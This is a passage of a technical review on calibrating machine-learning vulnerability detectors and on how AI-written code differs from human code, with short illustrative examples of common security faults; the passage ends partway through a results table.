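A team that can handle 98 false alarms from 9,800 clean functions can accept a false-alarm rate of 1%. It can aim for that rate by scoring 1,000 clean functions that were not in the training data and choosing the threshold that flags exactly ten of them.

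In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated this method with a 5% limit on the false-positive rate. The actual rate exceeded the limit about half the time, because the highest scores in any sample depend partly on chance.

They proposed a stricter rule. The user sorts the n clean scores from lowest to highest and takes the k-th as the threshold. The probability that the true false-positive rate exceeds the budget α is then at most

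v(k) = Σ C(n, j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n−j), summed over j from k to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The user picks the smallest k for which v(k) is no larger than an acceptable risk δ, such as 5%. With 1,000 clean functions, a 1% budget and a 5% risk, k is 996. Only four of the 1,000 functions can score above the threshold, instead of ten.

The rule also gives the smallest usable sample:

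n ≥ ln δ ÷ ln(1 − α)

At a 5% risk, a 5% budget requires at least 59 clean functions, a 1% budget requires 299, and a 0.5% budget, the limit Ding and colleagues used in their tests, requires 598. With the minimum sample, the threshold is the highest score among the clean functions. A larger sample allows a lower threshold, which improves recall.

Setting the threshold this way requires no vulnerable examples, so it is practical for a team with few known faults. But the sample has to be free of vulnerable functions. If a team used 1,000 unreviewed functions at 2% prevalence, about 20 would be vulnerable, and those might have some of the highest scores. The threshold would then be too high, and the screen would miss vulnerabilities it could have flagged within the budget.

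### Why the budget fails on different code

The guarantee holds only if the new clean functions come from the same distribution as the sample, which Tong and colleagues list as a limitation. If 5% of clean functions from a new source scored above the threshold, the team with a budget of 98 false alarms would get 490. If scores on the new code were generally lower, the team would stay within its budget but might find almost no vulnerable functions.

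In a test by Le and Huynh, the detector scored vulnerable functions too low to flag them. They chose a threshold on validation data and applied it to a separate, chronologically ordered test set in which 3.43% of functions were vulnerable. The detector still tended to rank vulnerable functions above clean ones, with a ROC-AUC of 0.782, but recall was zero in all five training runs, even though accuracy was 96.6%. The published rates imply that the test set contained about 30,800 functions, roughly 1,060 of them vulnerable. The five versions of the detector flagged 0, 0, 2, 5 and 22 functions, all of them clean.

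Poor ranking was probably a problem too, along with the threshold. PR-AUC was 0.110, about three times the random level, whereas UniXcoder scored about seven times the random level in the main test. A lower threshold would have found some vulnerabilities, but nobody can calculate how many because Le and Huynh no longer have the individual scores. If the scores of clean and vulnerable functions followed bell curves of equal width, a ROC-AUC of 0.782 would correspond to about 11% recall at a 1% false-positive rate. Recalibration would then restore the false-positive budget, but the screen would still miss about 89% of vulnerable functions.

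*Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a similar result. Two models kept a ROC-AUC of 0.84 to 0.86 on traffic from a different period, but detected only 8% of attacks at their old thresholds.

Unfamiliar code can also cause a detector to flag too many functions. In *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) trained CodeBERT on pairs of vulnerable and patched C and C++ functions. On projects absent from the training data, it flagged 50.7% of the patched functions. On vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024, the larger problem was that it missed 45.5% of the vulnerable functions. Le and Huynh also tested on new projects, but UniXcoder flagged almost none of the vulnerable functions in their test. So the kind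 of change in the code does not reliably predict whether a threshold will be too low or too high.

Ievtushenko and colleagues also converted the functions to vectors and measured each test function's distance from the training data as one minus its cosine similarity to the nearest training function. CodeBERT wrongly flagged 16.7% of patched functions in the closest tenth of the test set and 63.1% in the most distant tenth. All the clean functions in this test were patched versions of vulnerable ones. Patched functions are especially hard to recognise as clean, so the false-alarm rates would probably be lower on ordinary code.

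The model's confidence is a poor warning of this problem. Ievtushenko and colleagues trained a larger language model, Qwen2.5-Coder, on the same pairs. Its accuracy fell from 68% on the closest functions to 54% on the most distant, but its average confidence fell only from 81% to 78%.

Distance from the training data may be a better signal. A screen could skip distant functions and send them for another kind of check. CodeBERT's accuracy was 71.6% on the closest 30% of functions and 53.4% on the most distant 40%. But even among the closest 30%, it wrongly flagged about a third of the patched functions. If 40% of a new batch of 10,000 functions were too distant, 4,000 would also need the other check.

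The more direct remedy is to reset the threshold using clean functions from the new source. For AI-written code, these are reviewed functions written by the same agents. Le and Huynh recommend storing each threshold with its calibration data, expected prevalence, false-alarm budget and validation date, and recalibrating when monitoring shows that the code has changed.

### How much computing time the gate saves

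Filtering also saves computing time, because the first stage is much faster than the later ones. On one graphics card, Le and Huynh measured median times per function of 2.65 milliseconds for UniXcoder, 283 for the localiser and 503 for the explanation model. Without filtering, every function would go through all three models, which takes about 788 milliseconds per function.

A calculation of the time saved used 200 functions, half of them vulnerable. The first stage removed 95 of the 100 clean functions and passed all 100 vulnerable ones, so 105 went on to the slower stages. This cut the average time by 47%, to 415 milliseconds.

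In a normal batch, far fewer than half of the functions would be vulnerable, and the saving grows as vulnerabilities become rarer. If 2% of functions were vulnerable and the error rates stayed the same, only 6.9% of functions would go on to the second stage, a saving of about 93%. The perfect recall in this workload is also hard to reconcile with the main test, where UniXcoder found about 4% of the vulnerable functions.

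A first stage can save a lot of computing time simply because it misses most vulnerabilities. At the strictest setting in the first table, it would save over 99% of the computing time but miss 95% of the vulnerable functions. With the word-based classifier's error rates, it would save about 82%, or 1.8 hours for 10,000 functions. Rejecting the 1,662 false alarms would take a reviewer far longer than that, about 139 hours at five minutes each.

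## How AI-written code differs from the training code

A detector's scores on human-written code may not apply to AI-written code if the two differ in ways that affect the detector. Researchers have measured differences in function length, coding style and types of weakness, but did not run a two-stage detector on the code, so the effects on detection have to be inferred.

### The same functions written by people and by models

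*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compares 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C with AI-written versions of each. The human functions came from about 34,000 open-source repositories. For each one, three models received the signature (the function's name and inputs) and the docstring (a comment describing what the function should do), and each wrote its own version. The researchers generated these versions themselves, so there is no doubt that they are AI-written.

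The models were DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and an OpenAI model (GPT-3.5 Turbo for Python and Java, gpt-oss-20B for C). In the table, "paths" is the number of independent routes through a function, which rises with every branch. The security findings are warnings from Semgrep, a static analyser that matches patterns in source code.

| | Python | Java | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines per function, human | 12.8 | 14.1 | 26.4 |
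| Lines per function, average of the models | 6.6 | 7.8 | 11.4 |
| Paths per function, human | 4.0 | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| Paths per function, average of the models | 2.5 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Functions with a security finding, human | 5.6% | 3.0% | 8.9% |
| Functions with a security finding, range of the models | 5.7% to 8.0% | 6.1% to 19.6% | 6.7% to 9.4% |

The AI-written functions had about half as many lines as the human-written ones and somewhat more than half as many paths. Their lengths also varied less, with a standard deviation in C of about 8 lines, compared with 25 for the human-written functions. Improta and colleagues think the models left out error handling, unusual cases and checks on inputs. The researchers did not test whether the functions worked, so some of the short ones may be incomplete.

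To compare style, the researchers trained simple statistical models to predict each token from the five before it. A model trained on one author's code usually predicted that author's other code best. Models trained on AI-written code predicted human code especially badly, and in all three languages the main division was between the human authors and the AI models. Part of the difference came from naming, but when the researchers replaced all names and values with placeholders, human code was still the least predictable. In Python, it carried about 0.95 bits per token, compared with 0.75 to 0.82 for AI-written code.

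The security results depend on the programming language. In Python and Java, the models' code had 1.6 to 10.9 times as many high-severity findings as the human code. In Python, GPT-3.5 Turbo's code had 13,419 findings of command injection, where an attacker's input becomes part of a system command, compared with 2,243 in the human code. In Java, the most common finding for the humans and every model was sensitive information written to a log file, and DeepSeek-Coder's code had eight times as many of these findings as the human code.

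In C, the code from each of the three models had fewer high-severity findings than the human-written code, mainly because it had fewer buffer overflows. This is the most relevant comparison for existing detectors, since most of them target C and C++. It looks less favourable to the models after adjusting for function length. The next table uses average function lengths to estimate findings per 1,000 lines.

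| C code | Human | gpt-oss-20B | Qwen2.5-Coder | DeepSeek-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-severity findings | 13,565 | 5,941 | 6,580 | 11,491 |
| High-severity findings per 1,000 lines | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Buffer-overflow findings (CWE-120) | 29,164 | 22,454 | 14,231 | 16,786 |
| Buffer-overflow findings per 1,000 lines | 3.9 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 8.5 |

Only gpt-oss-20B had fewer high-severity findings per line than the human authors, and all three models had more buffer-overflow findings per line. The models' C functions seem to have had fewer memory findings mostly because they were shorter. The count per function is still the relevant one for a first stage that judges whole functions.

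### Older models, short prompts and static analysers

These results are a limited guide to code from current agents. The models are old and wrote single functions from short descriptions. Unlike a coding agent, they could not read the rest of a project, run tests or revise their work. The 512-token output limit also cut off any function longer than about 50 lines, but this probably explains little of the difference in average length, since most of the models' functions were far shorter.

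The findings are also warnings, not confirmed vulnerabilities. Semgrep would probably flag a `strcpy` even when the destination buffer is large enough, and it can miss faults that match none of its rules. Improta and colleagues argue that an analyser's errors affect all authors equally and so cancel out in comparisons. This holds only if the analyser is equally accurate on each author's style, and they acknowledge that it may not be.

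A smaller test with Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, suggests the difference in length may be disappearing. Improta and colleagues gave it 600 of the tasks, 200 in each language, with no output limit. Its functions averaged 98.7% of the human length in Python, 94.9% in Java and 78.7% in C. Improta and colleagues do not give the older models' lengths on the same 600 tasks, so the choice of tasks could account for part of the change.

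The difference in security findings did not disappear.

| Tasks with a finding | Python | Java | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any security finding, human | 15.5% | 12.5% | 40.0% |
| Any security finding, Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.0% | 16.0% | 46.5% |
| High-severity finding, human | 1.5% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| High-severity finding, Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.5% | 2.5% | 14.0% |

The increases in Python were statistically significant. The increase in C was borderline, and the one in Java could be due to chance. The additional findings belonged to types that were also more common in the older models' code, such as command injection in Python (26 findings against 8) and race conditions in C (18 against 9). A race condition is a fault that depends on the order in which operations run.

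The researchers chose tasks on which at least two of the older models had each produced three or more findings of any kind, including ordinary defects. Even the human versions of these tasks have far more security findings than the human versions in the full collection, so these percentages don't estimate how often code in general is vulnerable.

### AI-written code in real repositories

Code in public repositories is more realistic, but researchers have to work out which parts are AI-written. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, searched GitHub in February 2024 for phrases such as "by ChatGPT". They found 7,703 files in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, over 90% of them attributed to ChatGPT, and kept the 7,117 where the phrase was in a comment. The static analyser CodeQL reported at least one weakness with a CWE number in 861 of these, or 12.1%.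 Excluding AI tools with only a handful of files, the rate was 16% to 19% for Python, about 9% for JavaScript and 3% to 7% for TypeScript.

The 12.1% has no human comparison, so it does not show whether AI-written code is more or less vulnerable. It is also a share of files, which averaged about 160 lines, so it can't be compared with the per-function rates in the paired study. Some of the weaknesses may be in human code, because the researchers counted everything after the comment as AI-written and the first finding was typically 43 lines below it.

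Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, also relied on comments but worked out which function or file each comment described. When they checked 100 of the functions by hand, 87 were AI-written according to the comment. They compared this code with human code written in the same repositories before the first known use of AI there, and found small differences across more than 50 measures.

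This does not contradict the large difference in length that Improta and colleagues found, because Mao and colleagues chose human functions of similar length. The two studies may even agree, since most of the link between a function's complexity and its number of defects in the paired study also disappeared once the researchers adjusted for length.

Few developers label AI-written code in comments, so searching for those labels misses most of it. In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead combined several detectors of AI-written text and applied them to changes in 1,000 popular repositories and to more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs. On a test with equal numbers of human and AI-written files, the combined detector had 71.6% precision and 72.2% recall. Those figures imply that it labelled about 29% of the human files as AI-written.

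At that error rate, the detector would label about 29% of files as AI-written in a repository that contained none. Wang and colleagues report rates of 27% for C and 25% for Java, which the detector's mistakes alone could produce. The error rate may be different on recent code, because the human test files dated from 2008 to 2010, but the study can't be used to estimate how much C or Java code is AI-written.

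The same errors weaken the comparison of vulnerabilities. If a third of the files were really AI-written, about 44% of those labelled AI-written would be human-written. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in severity (p = 0.091), with medians of 7.0 for vulnerabilities in AI-written code and 7.1 for those in human-written code on a ten-point scale, but mixing the groups in this way could have hidden a real difference.

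The researchers found that AI-labelled code made up an unusually high share of some types of weakness, especially flaws in escaping output and in cryptography. They conclude that models repeat a narrow set of known mistakes rather than introducing entirely new kinds.

### What shorter functions do to the scores

Shorter functions should help the first stage in one respect, because more of them fit within CodeBERT's limit of 512 tokens, or about 50 lines. In the paired study, some human-written C functions would have exceeded this limit, but hardly any AI-written ones would have. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori's *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), an earlier version of the study that covered only Python and Java, found that AI-written functions were on average 6.75 lines and 64 tokens shorter than human-written ones.

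But a detector may also learn to score short functions as safe, because the vulnerable functions in its training data tend to be long. A first stage that learned this would tend to give short AI-written functions low scores, which would reduce both its false alarms and its recall. The studies do not show whether this effect is larger than the benefit of short functions fitting within the token limit.

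The effect on the second stage's scores is easier to calculate. If a function has n lines and g of them are vulnerable, a random ordering puts at least one of these in the top k with probability

P(hit) = 1 − C(n − g, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k lines from n. With one vulnerable line, this is simply k ÷ n. The table compares the average Java method in Le and Babar's data (35 lines), a function half as long, and the average C functions from the paired study. The last column is an average for functions with one vulnerable line.

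| Lines in the function | Top-10 hit by chance, one vulnerable line | Top-10 hit by chance, two vulnerable lines | Initial false alarms by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 29% | 50% | 17 |
| 26 (human C) | 38% | 63% | 12.5 |
| 17 | 59% | 85% | 8 |
| 11 (AI-written C) | 91% | 100% | 5 |

A detector can therefore score higher on AI-written code without being better at finding faults. Suppose it ranks the vulnerable line first in half of all functions and ranks the lines at random in the other half. Its Top-10 accuracy would be 64% on 35-line functions and 79% on 17-line functions.

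For the same reason, published scores are hard to interpret without the function lengths. *Are Latent Vulnerabilities Hidden Gems for Software Vulnerability Prediction?* (2024) reports average Top-10 accuracies of 82% to 85% for LineVul. That would be a good result on long functions, but randomly ordering the lines of a 12-line function with one vulnerable line would achieve 83% on average.

A measure that scales with function length, such as the share of vulnerable lines found in the top 20% of the ranking, which Chen and colleagues used, avoids most of this problem. A random ordering scores about 20% regardless of length, apart from rounding in very short functions. The top-1 accuracy expected by chance still rises as functions get shorter, but only from 3% at 35 lines to 6% at 17.

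Shorter functions give a reviewer less to read, but they also make the second stage less useful, because ten suggested lines are more than half of a 17-line function. If newer models write functions of nearly human length, as Claude Opus 4.8 did, the scores will be less inflated and the reduction in reading will be smaller. At 78.7% of the human length, a 35-line C function becomes about 28 lines, and the chance of a random Top-10 hit rises only from 29% to 36%.

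### How style could move the first stage's scores

CodeBERT's internal representation of a function carries information about whether a person or an AI wrote it. *Whitespaces Don't Lie* (Nirob, Ehsan and colleagues, 2026) used CodeBERT, without further training, to convert code samples, mostly in Python, into vectors. A logistic regression on these vectors distinguished human-written from AI-written code with an F1 of 96.5%. A classifier that used only measurable features of the code did slightly better, at 97.1%, and indentation was among its most useful features. Both classifiers learned from samples in the same collection as the test code, so they might do worse on code from newer models.

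A vulnerability detector built on CodeBERT multiplies the same kind of vector by its learned weights w, then converts the result into a probability. If the vectors of AI-written functions differ from those of human-written ones by an average of Δ, the result before conversion shifts by an average of w·Δ. With a threshold of 0.5, a shift of +0.5 would cause a false alarm on a clean function that would score 0.40 if written in a human style, because its score would rise to 0.52. A shift of −0.5 would lower a vulnerable function's score from 0.60 to 0.48, and the detector would miss it.

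The size and direction of this shift are unknown. It could be close to zero, because the detector may not use the features that reveal the author. If the shift were the same for all functions, their ranking would not change, and a new threshold would correct for the shift. If the shift varied between functions, the ranking would also get worse, and no threshold could fully compensate.

Coding style may affect a detector's verdicts, since Pintore and colleagues concluded that these depend mostly on non-vulnerable lines. In *VulStyle* (2026), Biringa, Abbas and colleagues built a detector that deliberately uses features of style, such as the kinds of statements and declarations a programmer chooses. They report F1 scores 4% to 48% higher than those of comparable models on two common datasets, and argue that some coding habits are associated with risky programming. Those habits may not indicate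 risk in AI-written code, so a detector that relies on them could be less accurate on it.

A change in style could also affect the second stage. LineVul ranks lines by the attention weights of its first-stage model, so the change could alter which lines rank highest. A localiser with its own model, such as LocVul's, would not depend on those weights, but the change in style could still affect its own model.

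### What a different mix of weaknesses could change

A detector's overall recall is an average over types of weakness:

recall = Σ (share of vulnerabilities of type c) × (recall for type c)

A detector's overall recall can therefore change even if it catches each type of fault as well as before. In the paired study, two kinds of buffer error and the use of dangerous functions made up 86% of the findings in human C code and 78% in gpt-oss-20B's. If a detector caught 60% of these faults and 20% of all others, its recall would fall from 54% on the human code to 51% on the model's.

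The mix of vulnerability types differs only slightly between human and AI-written code in C, but it differs greatly in Python. Command injection made up 9% of findings in human Python code and 34% in GPT-3.5 Turbo's, while missing checks for unusual conditions fell from 51% to 4%. A Python detector's recall could rise or fall a lot on AI-written code, depending on which of these flaws it detects well.

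Biringa and colleagues think detectors that read code as a sequence of tokens are good at finding flaws visible in the code's text, such as calls to unsafe functions. They expect these detectors to have more trouble with race conditions, misuse of cryptography and integer overflow, including overflow in calculating how much memory to reserve. Race conditions were more common in every model's C code than in the human code, which would tend to lower recall.

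The detector's precision also depends on how common vulnerabilities are. GPT-3.5 Turbo's Python functions were 1.4 times as likely as human-written ones to have a security finding. If real vulnerabilities increased in the same proportion, prevalence in the first section's invented batch would rise from 2% to 2.9%, and the same detector's precision would rise from 25% to 32%.

### Why familiar faults favour transfer

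The best argument that detectors will work on AI-written code is that language models learned to program from human code, including its mistakes. *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) tested this with known one-statement bugs from real projects. Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, reproduced the original bug up to twice as often as it wrote the correct code. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) reports that 44% of the bugs introduced by seven later models were identical to ones programmers had made in the same place. Both studies tested models at places where people had already made mistakes, so the rates do not apply to ordinary programming. Most of these bugs were also probably not vulnerabilities.

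The paired study gives broader support for C code. The same few weaknesses dominated the findings for both human authors and models, and buffer overflow was the most common for all four. Different models also seem to make similar mistakes. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Kahn and Hastings, 2026), three assistants wrote nine short Python scripts, and 14 of the 17 types of weakness found appeared in code from at least two assistants. The sample was very small, and another language model reviewed the code.

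Recent agents can also copy faults from the project they are working on. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed code at the sites of known memory-safety vulnerabilities in five C and C++ projects and asked agents to write it again. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions, differing only in how secure similar code elsewhere in the repository was. On average, the agents, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote secure code 35.4 percentage points less often when the similar code was insecure.

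This is stronger evidence than warnings from a static analyser, because the researchers built each program and ran an attack against it. When asked to explain a vulnerable choice, agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed code elsewhere in the project. An agent that copies a human fault this closely may produce code much like the code a detector was trained on. The effect was much smaller when agents wrote new web applications next to unrelated ones. Compared with having no neighbouring applications, having insecure ones lowered the share of correct and secure new applications by only 3.4% on average.

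An earlier experiment by Wu and colleagues found a different result. They showed language models either the vulnerable or the patched version of 200 functions from BigVul and then had them write code. Models that had seen the patched version reproduced the vulnerability no less often than those that had seen the vulnerable one. Wu and colleagues concluded that models resist copying a fault from a single example. The results may differ for agents because they explore a whole repository looking for code to follow.

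Types of fault common to human and AI-written code are only limited evidence that a detector will have good recall on the latter. Detectors often fail to distinguish a vulnerable function from its patched version even in human code, so they may still miss a familiar type of fault. Shared faults are also little help in predicting false alarms, which depend on how a detector scores clean AI-written functions. Measuring both recall and false alarms requires AI-written functions with reliable labels, which datasets such as LLMVul aim to provide.

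## Faults that have no known pattern or no single line

A line-level detector can find a fault only if the fault resembles something in the training data and is located in a specific line of code. The `strcpy` call in `greet` meets both conditions, but many faults fail at least one. The table sorts six kinds of fault by the evidence a detector would have.

| Fault | Is there a line to flag? | Is there a pattern to learn? |
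|---|---|---|
| Missing check | Usually the line that the check should protect | Sometimes, if similar code has the check |
| Fault spread over several functions | Yes, but often not in the function that needs fixing | Only from the functions together |
| Missing permission rule | The line that returns the data | No general one, since each application has its own rules |
| Wrong assumption about another component | Yes | Only for mistakes that recur |
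| Package that does not exist | The line that imports it | No, the answer is in the package index |
| Overflow in an allocation size | Yes | A weak one, since correct programs contain the same line |

### What these faults look like in code

The C function below simplifies one from a Linux driver that shares USB devices over a network.

```c
void put_device(struct device *dev) {
    spin_unlock(&dev->lock);
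}
```

One function in a kernel driver releases a lock, and it can crash the kernel if `dev` is a null pointer, one that points to nothing. The fix adds a check for this. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the original function looks correct on its own, because only certain error paths elsewhere in the driver call it with a null pointer.

*Beyond the Diff* (2026) reports that 21.5% to 27.8% of vulnerable functions, depending on the data, get no line label from the usual method because their fixes only add code. So its dataset also labels an existing line connected to the new code, such as the operation that a new check protects. In `put_device`, that is the `spin_unlock` line, which is a sensible line to label.

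Faults with no exploitable line may be rare. For *SBVUL* (2026), reviewers marked the exploitable statements in 200 vulnerable functions, starting from suggestions by Claude Opus 5.5. The patches had modified only 37% of these statements, but the reviewers dropped only four functions for having no exploitable statement. However, the sample consists of known vulnerabilities, and faults caused by missing code may be less likely to be noticed.

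A fault can also have a clear line in the wrong function. This example simplifies a vulnerability in the video software FFmpeg.

```c
void decode_levels(Ctx *s) {
    int width = s->linelen[s->levels - 1];
    /* ... */
}

void decode(Ctx *s) {
    decode_levels(s);
}
```

If `levels` is 0, the program reads position −1, before the start of the array. The fix adds a check to `decode`, but the bad read happens in `decode_levels`. A function-level detector receives `decode`, which contains a harmless call, separately from `decode_levels`, which contains an array access that is safe whenever the caller has checked `levels`.

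Permission rules are harder still, because even the whole program may not settle the question. Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026), in *ABSENTIA*, give an example similar to this one:

```python
@login_required
def get_invoice(invoice_id):
    return Invoice.query.get(invoice_id)
```

Any logged-in user can read any invoice by changing the number in the request. The fix returns an invoice only if it belongs to the user's account. But the original code would be correct in an application where all users share their invoices.

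A permission check can also be present but cover the wrong thing. Sun and Meng (2026), in *DREA*, describe a Python method that checked whether the user could publish drafts in general, but not whether the user could publish that particular draft. A detector that had learned to look for a permission check would probably pass the method as safe.

One way to find missing checks is to compare similar functions. If nine functions check a value before an operation and a tenth does not, the tenth is suspicious. *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026) notes that this method is common for systems code, but that finding missing permission checks also requires knowing whose value the program is using.

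Duarte and colleagues had language-model agents infer the rule for each entry point of a web application and then look for a request that would break it. The agents found 19 of 30 known permission faults. The same model without this procedure found three, and the static analysers CodeQL and Semgrep found none. The method produced about 77 reports per application. A human reviewer checked a sample of these reports and confirmed only 42%.

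The next example depends on a wrong assumption about another component, the browser. `HOME` holds the website's address, which ends in `shop.example`.

```python
if url.startswith(HOME):
    return redirect(url)
```

The check should keep visitors on the site, but an attacker can supply an address that continues with `@evil.example`. Browsers treat the text before the @ sign as a user name, so the visitor ends up at `evil.example`. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) found that GPT-4o frequently offered a more elaborate version of this code as secure, and static analysers did not flag it. When the researchers mentioned the risk of such redirects, the model found and fixed the problem.

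Finally, a program can import a package that does not exist:

```python
from safe_csv_loader import load
```

Models sometimes write code that imports a package whose name they invented. The line looks like any other import, but an attacker can register the name and fill the package with malicious code. *PackMonitor* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 19.7% of the packages that models recommended did not exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) puts the rate lower, at 3.6% to 5.0%, for this year's frontier models, but even the best of them invented 605 different names over about 40,000 prompts. Someone had already registered some of the invented names, and at least one of those packages contained malware.

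Looking up each package is a much better test than anything a detector could learn from the code, but checking that the name exists is not enough. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names invented by small local models already existed in the Python package index as low-quality placeholders or lookalikes.

### How an allocation size wraps around

The allocation overflow needs only one line of C:

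```c
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

This reserves memory for `n` integers of 4 bytes each. With 32-bit arithmetic, the computer keeps only the remainder after dividing by 2³², or 4,294,967,296:

bytes reserved = (4 × n) mod 2³²

| n | 4 × n | Bytes reserved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 40 |
| 1,073,741,823 | 4,294,967,292 | 4,294,967,292 |
| 1,073,741,824 | 4,294,967,296 | 0 |
| 1,073,741,825 | 4,294,967,300 | 4 |

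In the last row, `malloc` succeeds but reserves room for only one integer. If the program then stores `n` integers, the second one falls outside the buffer. The program can prevent this by rejecting any `n` larger than the maximum size divided by `sizeof(int)` before multiplying.

The line is the normal way to allocate an array in C, and it is correct whenever `n` is small enough. The same line appears in both the vulnerable and the patched version. A detector would have to work out how large `n` can get, which may depend on a distant function. It would also need the machine's integer size, which the source code usually does not state.

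Most current desktop and server systems calculate allocation sizes with 64 bits, so the request in the last row would correctly be about 4.3 billion bytes. On these systems, the product can wrap around to a small number only if `n` is a 64-bit number of at least 2⁶². The fault is therefore mainly a concern on 32-bit and embedded systems, or where a program stores the size in a 32-bit variable.

A line like this may also rank low in the second stage. *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (2026), a study of ranking changed lines within commits, found that conspicuous checks can draw more attention than the vulnerable line.

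### The *Broken by Default* study

Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, looked for this overflow and other weaknesses in AI-written code. They gave 500 prompts to seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, and analysed the 3,500 resulting programs with their own tool, COBALT, which flagged 55.8% of them.

COBALT first searches for suspicious patterns, such as an allocation without a size check. For some of these, it writes a formula and passes it to Z3, a solver that looks for values that make a formula true. For the allocation above, the formula is true when a 32-bit `n` gives a product smaller than `n`. Z3 returns a value such as 2³⁰ + 1, the last row of the table. Blain and Noiseux count 1,055 findings as proven in this way.

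The proof shows only that the arithmetic can wrap around, not that an attacker controls `n`. The formula treats `n` as a free variable, so Z3 can assign it any value. As Blain and Noiseux describe it, the formula contains nothing else about the program, and Z3 would give the same answer for every program with this allocation. If every caller limited `n` to 100, the overflow could not happen, but the formula would still have a solution. COBALT relies on its pattern search to determine whether the program has a suitable check.

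Blain and Noiseux also tried to trigger seven selected findings in test programs. Six produced a fault, though one of these was a request for too much memory rather than an overflow. They supplied the dangerous inputs themselves, so the tests do not show that an attacker could reach the code in a real application.

Every prompt asked for something security-sensitive, so the 55.8% is not an estimate for AI-written code in general. The rate was 87% for integer arithmetic, 67% for memory allocation, 56% for input handling, 44% for authentication and 25% for cryptography. Each category had the same number of prompts, so the average depends heavily on the choice of categories. Without integer arithmetic and memory allocation, it would be about 42%.

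The comparison with static analysers used a separate, smaller set of 250 programs written by five models. Z3 had confirmed findings in 90 programs. Six analysers together flagged only two of these, and CodeQL flagged none. Both flags were for the use of `strcat`, a risky text function, rather than for the overflow.

This comparison counted a program as vulnerable only if COBALT reported it as vulnerable, so no other tool could score higher. Blain and Noiseux also founded Cobalt AI, which gives them a commercial interest in the result. They give the solver's formula only for integer overflow, but 22 of the 90 programs were in Python, whose integers do not overflow, so it is unclear what the solver proved about the Python programs.

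Still, the analysers plausibly miss most unguarded allocations in C. This may even be a reasonable choice by their developers, since a tool that flagged every such line would raise many false alarms in programs where `n` is always small.

Blain and Noiseux did not test any learned detectors. Some evidence from human-written code suggests that such detectors can catch some integer overflows. In the 2026 study by Li and colleagues, UniXcoder judged 27 of 42 functions (64%) correctly in PrimeVul's integer-overflow category, compared with 57% over all types. Half of the functions were vulnerable, so guessing would get about 21 right, and the difference could easily be luck.

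In another test, Blain and Noiseux asked each model to review those of its own programs in which a solver had confirmed a vulnerability. The models called 70 of 89 (79%) vulnerable, which suggests that they can often recognize weaknesses they have just introduced. But the test included no clean programs, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%. The result is therefore weak evidence of how useful self-review would be as a screen.

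### Code that passes static checks but fails when run

Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, tested whether Python code that passes static checks can still be exploited when it runs. The static analysers Bandit and Semgrep flagged 701 of their 1,355 samples. A language model then suggested 394 possible weaknesses in 235 of the remaining 654 files. An agent using the same model wrote attacks for each suggestion and ran them in isolated containers. It repeated the process five times, and a weakness counted as confirmed if at least three runs succeeded.

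The agent confirmed a weakness in 83 files, or 12.7% of those that had passed the static checks. Including partial successes raises this to 95 files, or 14.5%.

These rates depend heavily on the samples. RedCode, a benchmark of deliberately risky code, supplied 106 of the 120 confirmed weaknesses. The agent confirmed only two of 37 suggestions in SecurityEval, a set of ordinary-looking programming tasks, and 12 of 42 in CyberNative, which contains code written by language models. None of the samples came from a coding agent working on a real project.

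The same model suggested and confirmed the weaknesses, and no person checked the confirmations, so some may be wrong. Pourleyli and colleagues ran no attacks on the 419 files in which the model suggested no weaknesses, so some of those may also be exploitable.

Many of the confirmed weaknesses have a recognisable line. In 29 cases the program used random numbers that were too predictable, often because of a single call to the wrong function. A static analyser could catch these with another rule, and a learned detector could with suitable training examples. The six cases of missing authorisation are closer to the faults that have no general pattern. Neither analyser reported anything of that type in the whole collection.

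Firouzi and Ghafari provide better evidence that static checks miss faults in AI-written code, because people labelled their samples. Of 1,080 Python programs generated by GPT-4o, 39% contained the weakness the task was designed to test. CodeQL found 34% of the vulnerable programs and Semgrep found 54%.

Running the code has limits too. The allocation in the previous example works for every ordinary value of `n`, so a test would find the overflow only if it used a value above a billion. Running the code is also slow; Pourleyli and colleagues' pipeline took almost 29 hours.

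### Detectors and faults that cross functions

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Function-Level Vulnerability Detectors for Inter-Procedural Vulnerabilities*, measured how common cross-function faults are. For each of 769 known vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects, they recorded which function the fix changed and in which function the fault took effect. In 24.3% of cases these were different functions, as in the FFmpeg example, and the path between them involved 2.8 functions on average.

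They then tested five detectors, setting each one's threshold so that it missed 20% of the vulnerable functions overall. The table gives the results for the functions that the fixes changed.

| | Recall, fault within one function | False-positive rate | Recall, fault across functions | False-positive rate |
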